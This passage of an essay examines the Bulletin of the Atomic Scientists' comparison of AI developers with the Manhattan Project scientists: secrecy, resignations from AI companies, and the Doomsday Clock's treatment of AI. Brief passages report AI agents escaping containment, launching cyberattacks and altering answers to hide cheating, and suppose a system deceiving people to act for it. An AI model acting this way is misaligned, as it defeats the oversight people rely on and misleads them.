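Mecklin answered that he did not see the discontinuity, since the magazine had always published conflicting views. He also said that Goudarzi had "merely noted" that AI was already causing problems and that some observers suspected a distraction. This is milder than what she wrote, because the suggestion about the brakes was her own. Mecklin addressed only whether the magazine is consistent, not whether an AI executive who raises the alarm deserves the same hearing as Leo Szilard or Eugene Rabinowitch.

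The Bulletin's founders started the magazine after the war, when the weapon already existed, whereas AI executives issue warnings while their companies train the next model. This timing makes the executives look worse, but it also makes their warnings more useful, because they come before any catastrophe. The Chicago scientists did warn the government before Hiroshima, in June 1945, but their report was secret.

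The founders also had a wartime purpose. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project to get the bomb before Germany did, which is a much better justification than launching a product. But it doesn't explain as well why they continued. A scientist who worries about AI points out in Scientific American that the German effort stopped in 1944. According to ZNetwork, the German threat "had all but vanished" by April 1945, yet nearly everyone kept working.

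AI companies have a similar reason for continuing. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, complained in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and say they are locked in a race. Each company helps create that race by competing. The race is also more real than the one with Germany turned out to be, since the leading companies are close together.

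The difference in profit is harder to dismiss. DuPont, worried about its reputation as a wartime profiteer, built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies expect to make a great deal of money from the technology they warn about. Anthropic also acknowledges existential risks in its prospectus, the document a company gives potential shareholders, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Lawyers put risks in a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so although the passage isn't an advertisement, it is weak evidence of a troubled conscience.

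The founders' actions after the war probably matter more than any of this. According to Portside, they fought the Army over secrecy, gave lectures, and gathered support for the Atomic Energy Act, which put the technology under a civilian agency accountable to the president and Congress. AI developers who want the same credit could be asked to support a specific law that limits their own companies.

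### General Groves and the Smyth Report

In July 2025 the Bulletin published a more radical challenge to Oppenheimer's place in the story, *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Anker, 2025). Anker, a historian of science at New York University, argues that the US government deliberately made Oppenheimer famous. He thinks the credit, which he calls a very questionable honour, should go to Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project. The article doesn't mention AI.

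On the day of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson attributed the bomb largely to Oppenheimer's "genius" and leadership. Within days the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It sold 127,000 copies in its first eight printings. As the only account, it also served as a guide to what anyone else could say. Groves had placed a New York Times reporter, William L. Laurence, inside the project as the only person authorised to write about the weapon.

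Anker thinks this publicity worked by directing attention to a few physicists at Los Alamos. Readers learned much more about a tormented genius and a great scientific achievement than about how the bomb worked, what radiation did to people in Japan, or the uranium miners, soldiers and factory workers who later got cancer. Anker sees Christopher Nolan's film as the latest version of the same story.

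Richard Rhodes supports part of this. In the Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer* (2023), he writes that Oppenheimer has eclipsed Groves, and that Los Alamos has eclipsed the "armies of workers and vast factories" at Hanford and Oak Ridge. But Rhodes describes a history fading into myth, which can happen without anyone planning it.

Anker's evidence for a plan is mixed. The words he quotes in praise of Oppenheimer are Stimson's, not Smyth's. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and need information to exercise it, which seems inconsistent with a report meant to stop people thinking. Physicists may have dominated the report partly because their work was less secret than the engineering.

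Anker also points out that Oppenheimer earned $10,000 a year while Roger Williams, a DuPont chemist, earned $26,400. The difference mostly shows that industry paid better than universities. Williams ran DuPont's plutonium work, but Anker mistakenly puts him in charge of Kellex, the M. W. Kellogg subsidiary behind a uranium enrichment plant.

Anker ends the essay by saying that giving scientists the credit leads to "fruitless debates about the moral responsibility of scientists", when people should put moral questions about bombs to the military and political authorities who want to use them. President Harry Truman took a similar view. In a scene from Nolan's film that Physics Today calls largely accurate, Oppenheimer tells Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman replies, "You didn't drop the bomb, I did."

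Anker divides the responsibility too neatly. Oppenheimer sat on the panel of four scientists that advised the government in June 1945 on how to use the bomb, and the panel saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Chicago scientists wanted a demonstration first, and Oppenheimer's advice helped defeat their proposal. Truman made the decision, but that doesn't make Oppenheimer's part in it trivial, because sharing responsibility for an act doesn't necessarily halve each person's blame.

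Anker's argument could apply to AI, though he does not make that connection himself. Stories about brilliant and anxious AI researchers could hide the people who label data, the communities near data centres, and the officials who decide how to use AI in war. Goudarzi makes a similar point about the human labour behind chatbots.

But the argument excuses AI executives less than it excuses scientists. Groves ran a government project and answered to the president. The chief executive of a private AI company decides what to build and when to release it, often without needing any official's approval. He is more like Groves than Oppenheimer, and by Anker's reasoning he is one of the authorities who should answer the moral questions.

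The Bulletin paired Anker's essay with one by the historian Eric Singer, "Oppenheimer has become a folk hero. Kids should embrace his complexity". Singer (2025) describes a man who was in turn a brilliant scientist, a war hero, a political traitor, a nobody, a martyr and a cultural icon, and wants schools to teach all of it. Singer, who adapted a biography of Oppenheimer for young readers, shares some of Anker's concerns. He was disappointed that the film left out the effects of the bombs on Japan, according to WSHU's *Book Review* (2025). Unlike Anker, who would say farewell to Oppenheimer, Singer would keep him as an example of someone making decisions under pressure. Singer answered "it's complicated" when children asked him whether Oppenheimer had imagined the unintended consequences of his work.

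Common Dreams, in the December 2026 piece that applies the bomb's history to AI developers, disagrees with Anker more directly. It concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. The June 1945 panel is good evidence of influence, but the defeat of the Chicago scientists suggests that scientists could influence the government much more easily when they agreed with it.

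### State secrets and company secrets

By 1953, Oppenheimer thought secrecy was doing serious damage. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953), published in the Bulletin that July, he called for "candor" from officials towards the American people. He still had his security clearance and had to follow the rules he was criticising. He said of the arms race, "I must reveal its nature without revealing anything."

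He begins by arguing that democratic decisions rely on debate inside government and on a public that is confident it knows the truth. But responsible people will not offer an opinion when they believe that somebody else knows the facts and they don't. So when only a few people know the basic facts about nuclear weapons, there can be no real public opinion about them.

Oppenheimer thought secrecy also made experts' advice worse. He mentions a former president who had publicly doubted the evidence about Soviet atomic weapons, and two leaders of the wartime project who had shared the doubt. One, an officer "in over-all charge of the Manhattan District", was evidently Groves. The two leaders no longer had access to the evidence, so their public advice was wrong. Oppenheimer also describes an air defence officer who said the policy was to protect the country's striking force and not really the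 country. Oppenheimer thought such follies happened when facts were "too secret for discussion, and thus for thought".

Oppenheimer accepted that some secrets were legitimate, including important ones about atomic energy. But he wanted the government to release the probable effects of the weapons, roughly how many there were, the changes likely in the next few years, and a general estimate of the enemy's position. He thought the Soviet Union already had this information, and that it would be dangerous if it did not.

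A similar line would make sense for AI. A company has good reason to guard a model's trained parameters, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model. It has less reason to hide how often its systems have broken out of a test environment, what its unreleased models can do, or how fast it expects them to improve. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. The public needs to know about such incidents for the same reason it needed to know roughly what a hydrogen bomb could do.

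Atomic secrecy and AI secrecy exclude different people. The Nation (2025) points out that wartime secrecy gave the public no chance to deliberate about the bomb, because people did not know it existed. Today anyone can use a chatbot and read warnings about it. But the government knew its own atomic secrets in 1953, while an AI company may know important things about its models that no government does. AI companies also have weaker reasons for secrecy, since they are often worried about losing customers to a competitor, whereas Oppenheimer's opponents were worried about a hostile nuclear power.

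Confidentiality also makes the hype objection very hard to settle. If a company says its next model is dangerous and nobody outside the company can test it, people can only guess at the company's motives. Independent tests would let them judge the danger without deciding whether the chief executive is sincere.

### Resignations from the AI companies

Some AI researchers have done what Goudarzi thought frightened developers should do. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He had left OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. Philbrick (2026) quotes him as saying of both companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." An Anthropic safety researcher had also quit earlier that year, warning that the "world is in peril".

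By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. AFP (2026) had reported in mid-September that such departures had intensified fears about the dangers of AI.

These resignations are evidence against the cynical version of the hype objection. Coxon gave up his job to deliver the warning and criticised his employer in doing so, so he was probably not trying to advertise its products. But his sincerity doesn't show that he is right, or that the executives who stayed are sincere.

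They also resemble the one famous resignation from the Manhattan Project. An earlier article in Common Dreams describes the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave on ethical grounds. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and the work there went on without him. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and he did not publish his full account until 1985, in the Bulletin. Coxon could post his reasons on social media at once, though company confidentiality may have kept him from giving details. A single resignation is most likely to have an effect if the person explains it publicly.

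Bengio wants many more people to leave. On 8 October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published his open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026) includes himself among the people at fault. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, but ChatGPT made this impossible to keep up.

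His confession suggests that developers who keep building may believe whatever lets them go on doing work they love, rather than lying or calmly deciding to take the risk. The hype objection leaves out this possibility. If it is true, both their reassurances and their claims that a race leaves them no choice would be less trustworthy.

The obvious objection to Bengio is that if the most cautious researchers leave, less cautious ones will make the decisions. Those who stay can refuse particular tasks, argue with managers and notice dangers that outsiders would miss. The history of the bomb supports this argument only partly. The Chicago scientists stayed and argued from the inside, but they lost. They had more success after the war, when they took their case to the public and Congress. People listened partly because the scientists had worked on the bomb.

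Leaving would be more effective if many researchers did it together, since a company can replace one person fairly easily but would struggle to replace a whole team. But if Coxon is right that the companies are heading for AI that improves itself, they will need fewer human researchers over time, and a mass resignation will do less to slow them down.

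## How the Doomsday Clock came to cite AI

Goudarzi, Anker and the Bulletin's other contributors speak only for themselves, but once a year the magazine publishes a collective judgement about the dangers facing the world, as a time on the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the time was 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been, and AI was among the reasons.

### Who sets the Clock and what it measures

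The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Clock's time. It had 22 members in 2023, according to Physics World's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023). It consults the Board of Sponsors, which Oppenheimer first chaired and which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026.

For its first sixty years the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. Kennette Benedict, who became the Bulletin's executive director in 2005, wanted it to cover climate change and other technologies as well. She told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that some colleagues thought this would dilute the magazine's mission. She won the argument in 2007, and AI later became one of the technologies the Clock covered. In 2008 she split the Bulletin's board into a governing board, which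 took charge of finances and communications, and the Science and Security Board, which took over the Clock.

No formula converts 85 seconds to midnight into a probability of catastrophe, and the experts do not publish how much nuclear weapons, climate change and AI each contribute to the setting. The Clock also does not follow events from day to day. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Bulletin moved it back to twelve minutes the next year, after a treaty banned most nuclear tests.

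*Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quotes Daniel Holz, the physicist who chaired the Science and Security Board in 2025, as saying that the Clock's purpose was "to start a global conversation". That year the board moved the Clock by one second and asked people to treat even this as a sign of extreme danger. A one-second move makes sense as a warning, though it would be absurdly precise as a measurement.

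### The statements from 2023 to 2026

When the board addressed AI in 2023, its members had already warned in 2020 about AI in military command systems and in weapons that could kill without human supervision.

In January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, the board moved the Clock from 100 seconds to midnight to 90, largely because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Neither the Bulletin's main statement, *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), nor its press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), mentions AI. The release's section on disinformation and disruptive technology covers election deniers, Chinese surveillance and Russian threats against satellites. The board mainly asked the United States to keep talking to Moscow.

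The Clock stayed at 90 seconds in 2024, but AI now had its own section in the Bulletin's main statement, *A moment of historic danger* (2024). The board expected AI to magnify disinformation, which could prevent the world from dealing with nuclear risks, pandemics and climate change. It worried that language models would help people obtain and use biological agents even if they lacked the know-how. It was also concerned about weapons that find and destroy targets without human intervention, and warned that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could threaten humanity directly.

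The board welcomed the European Union's proposed rules and President Biden's executive order, but called these and other measures "only tiny steps" and asked for more global governance. In the longer discussion of technology that accompanied *A moment of historic danger*, it suggested that countries first agree on which areas need rules, such as military uses and biotechnology, and then on the rules themselves.

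In January 2025 the board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025) said that advances in AI had increased the risk of someone designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. The board also cited the use of AI for military targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, questioned how far governments would let machines make military decisions, including nuclear ones, and repeated its warning about disinformation. The main statement made no request specific to AI, but it asked the United States, China and Russia to start talking about all the global threats together.

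On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight and blamed a failure of leadership. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) noted that people were using language models in critical processes although the models still "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. It criticised the Trump administration for revoking Biden's order on AI safety. It also again raised disinformation, new pathogens and the spread of AI through the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces.

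The board's requests were more specific than before. It wanted countries to cooperate against the use of AI to create biological threats. It also wanted the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control. This is the system of sensors, communications and people that a government relies on to detect an attack and order a response. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably support that decision. The board answered in the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see into would be dangerous even with a human in charge.

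The board has announced its last four settings in late January, so the next is due in January 2027.

### A danger of its own or a threat multiplier

AI could be dangerous in itself, for example if a very capable system escaped human control. It could also make other dangers worse. Mecklin described the Bulletin's interest in disruptive technologies this way in 2020, calling them a sort of "threat multiplier" for nuclear weapons and climate change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The distinction matters for policy because abolishing nuclear weapons would stop AI from making nuclear war more likely, but a system beyond human control would still be a threat.

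The board has mostly treated AI as a multiplier of other threats. In 2025 it called disinformation a multiplier and said AI makes it easier to spread and harder to detect. In this account, AI affects nuclear risk indirectly, by worsening disinformation, which worsens the way societies handle that risk. In 2026 the board listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among apocalyptic dangers but did not describe how AI might cause an apocalypse by itself.

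It had come closest to discussing this in 2024, when it called the existential risk from AI "highly contested" and reported both some experts' fears and the objection that such fears distract from present harms. It then argued that AI can do physical harm only when linked to devices that act on the world. If someone connected ChatGPT to the nuclear launch button, it wrote, the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons, not the AI.

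This is an odd way to divide the danger, because the chatbot, though harmless without the warheads, would be the reason they were no longer under human control. The point about devices is true but not very reassuring, because a system with no machinery of its own might pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so.

Disagreement among experts may explain some of the board's caution. In June 2023 Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that scientists and policy experts differed significantly over whether artificial general intelligence would ever exist and, if so, how soon. He used the term to mean a machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity. He said members of the Science and Security Board had discussed these differences, but he did not say how the members themselves divided. A panel that has to settle on a single time for the Clock can probably agree about autonomous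 weapons more easily than about superintelligence. The board's emphasis on AI as a multiplier is therefore weak evidence that its members think AI is safe in other respects.

### How present AI could help to start a nuclear war

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar who was on the Science and Security Board in 2025, made a detailed case for the multiplier view in the Bulletin on 2 October 2026. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that ordinary human error may be enough for a catastrophe if machines amplify it, even if the AI neither launches a weapon nor recommends a strike.

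They begin with psychic numbing, which means that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Leaders in a crisis also concentrate on immediate goals, such as saving their troops, while the famine and social collapse that would follow a nuclear war seem vague and remote. AI adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them. Some of these will be false, but even accurate information can mislead. In one example, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads hostile preparations into it.

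Their evidence for numbing is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined that the United States was fighting a ground war with Iran. It could win by continuing to fight, or it could end the war sooner and without losing more troops by launching a nuclear strike on a major city. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, 27.6% still preferred it.

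The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment shows that accurate casualty figures don't guarantee a sensible decision, so AI could do harm even if it never hallucinated. The side-by-side result is more troubling, because planning software could make a terrible option more attractive by listing it next to a slightly worse one, with every number correct. The experiment can't show that AI makes nuclear war more likely, since it did not involve AI and the participants were not presidents or generals. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses, even when AI adds pressure to act.

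Something like this may already have happened, although with false information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. Biddle writes that this could have led to human extinction. That would have taken several more steps, including a Chinese military response and a decision by someone to use nuclear weapons. But the case supports Slovic and Lin's main point, because a human was directly supervising the model.

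### The case that AI will not decide on a launch

Peter W. Singer, who writes about the technology of war (not Eric Singer, who wrote about Oppenheimer for the Bulletin), thinks researchers worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to AI. An enemy could try to fool the system with false data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

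His main reason is that leaders will not give up the most important decision they could ever make, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so than elected ones. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

This is convincing about the launch itself, but less convincing about his further claim that leaders would not consult AI about a strike. A president can receive AI-generated advice without asking a chatbot for it, because the officials who prepare the briefing may have used one, as the analyst at Special Operations Command did. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to every nuclear-armed state. That would be worthwhile, but a rule about launch decisions would not cover the intelligence and analysis that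 come before them.

Singer agrees with Slovic and Lin more than his title suggests. He thinks AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, by intensifying arms races, confusing leaders about what their rivals can do, and guiding weapons that leave less time to respond. He would prioritise regulating hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets and could, he says, cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That example is questionable because early-warning satellites can detect a glider's rocket launch much as they detect any other missile launch.

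He is wrong about the Clock. He writes that fear of "the incorporation of AI into nuclear decision-making" had grown so great that the Bulletin moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. Those words do not appear in the main statement or in its longer section on technology. The board wrote much more about fighting that involved nuclear powers, the arms race, the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, climate change and biological threats. In the main statement, it mentioned AI in nuclear command only in the last of its four requests. The Bulletin's press release (Starkey, 2026) also lists AI as one factor among several. AI contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the board can tell whether the Clock would have been set differently without it.

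### The Rome declaration

On 16 July 2026, after Singer's article and before Slovic and Lin's, a group of Nobel laureates and other scholars linked the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons in a declaration in Rome. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) covered it for the Bulletin in *AI for peace* and counted over a dozen laureates among the signatories. In *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, Adibuah (2026) puts the total at more than 200. The group had met at the Vatican and was inspired by an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV. Holz spoke at the ceremony.

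The signatories called for responsible AI development and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. They wanted to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear", a form of the nuclear analogy that treats competition in AI as a second arms race. Bartonitschek reports in *Internationale Fachleute warnen vor Einsatz von KI bei Atomwaffen* that the signatories also asked for binding rules on AI and for humans to keep control of decisions about war and nuclear weapons.

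A government could accept the demand for human control even if it thought AI was nothing like a bomb, and Biden and Xi had already accepted part of it. It is much less clear what disarmament would mean for AI, because its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones. The physicist David Gross, one of the laureates, conceded that people had heard the declaration's suggestions before, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*.

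### The AI Power Trip and its funding

The Bulletin has expanded its reporting on AI with money from an organisation that campaigns on the subject. In October 2025 it announced "The AI Power Trip", a year-long series on how the people and organisations developing AI are gaining control over government, information, energy and the military-industrial complex. The announcement, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. That December, Mecklin described the funding as "significant" and said the project included major investigative reporting.

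Readers may reasonably wonder whether the money affects what the magazine publishes about AI. The Bulletin describes itself as an independent non-profit and has a web page on editorial independence. A rule against interference can protect individual articles, but a donor can still influence a magazine by funding work on some subjects and not others. In this case the subject is corporate power, which is closer to the concerns of people who make the hype objection than to the fear of superintelligence.

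The series can't be the reason the Clock cites AI, because the board had already given AI its own section in the January 2024 Clock statement, well before the series began. Benedict's 2008 reform also put different boards in charge of fundraising and the Clock. The separation is incomplete because the Science and Security Board also advises on editorial content.

### Whether the Clock commits the Bulletin to the Oppenheimer comparison

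Readers could easily take the Doomsday Clock's mention of AI as an endorsement of the Oppenheimer comparison. The Clock's imagery comes from the countdown to a nuclear explosion, and the Bulletin introduced its 2024 and 2026 statements by naming Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project scientists among its founders. In a description of itself below the statements, it also writes that scientists who produce technological advances "bear a special responsibility". If that applies to AI researchers, the Bulletin has already accepted much of the comparison.

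The Clock also covers climate change, so a threat can be included without having a counterpart to Oppenheimer. The board addresses its requests about AI to governments and legislators, not to AI companies or their researchers. If AI mainly multiplies other threats, it resembles an unreliable early-warning radar more than the bomb. The engineers who built such a radar would share responsibility for a war it caused, but their position would differ from Oppenheimer's because his weapon worked as intended.

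These objections are stronger, at least when applied to the Clock. By citing AI, the board commits itself to the view that AI adds to the risk of catastrophe and that governments should reduce that risk. The sentence about special responsibility goes further, but it covers virologists as much as AI researchers and doesn't specify how much responsibility any of them bears. The board also has not adopted Bronson's argument about an "Oppenheimer moment" in its statements.
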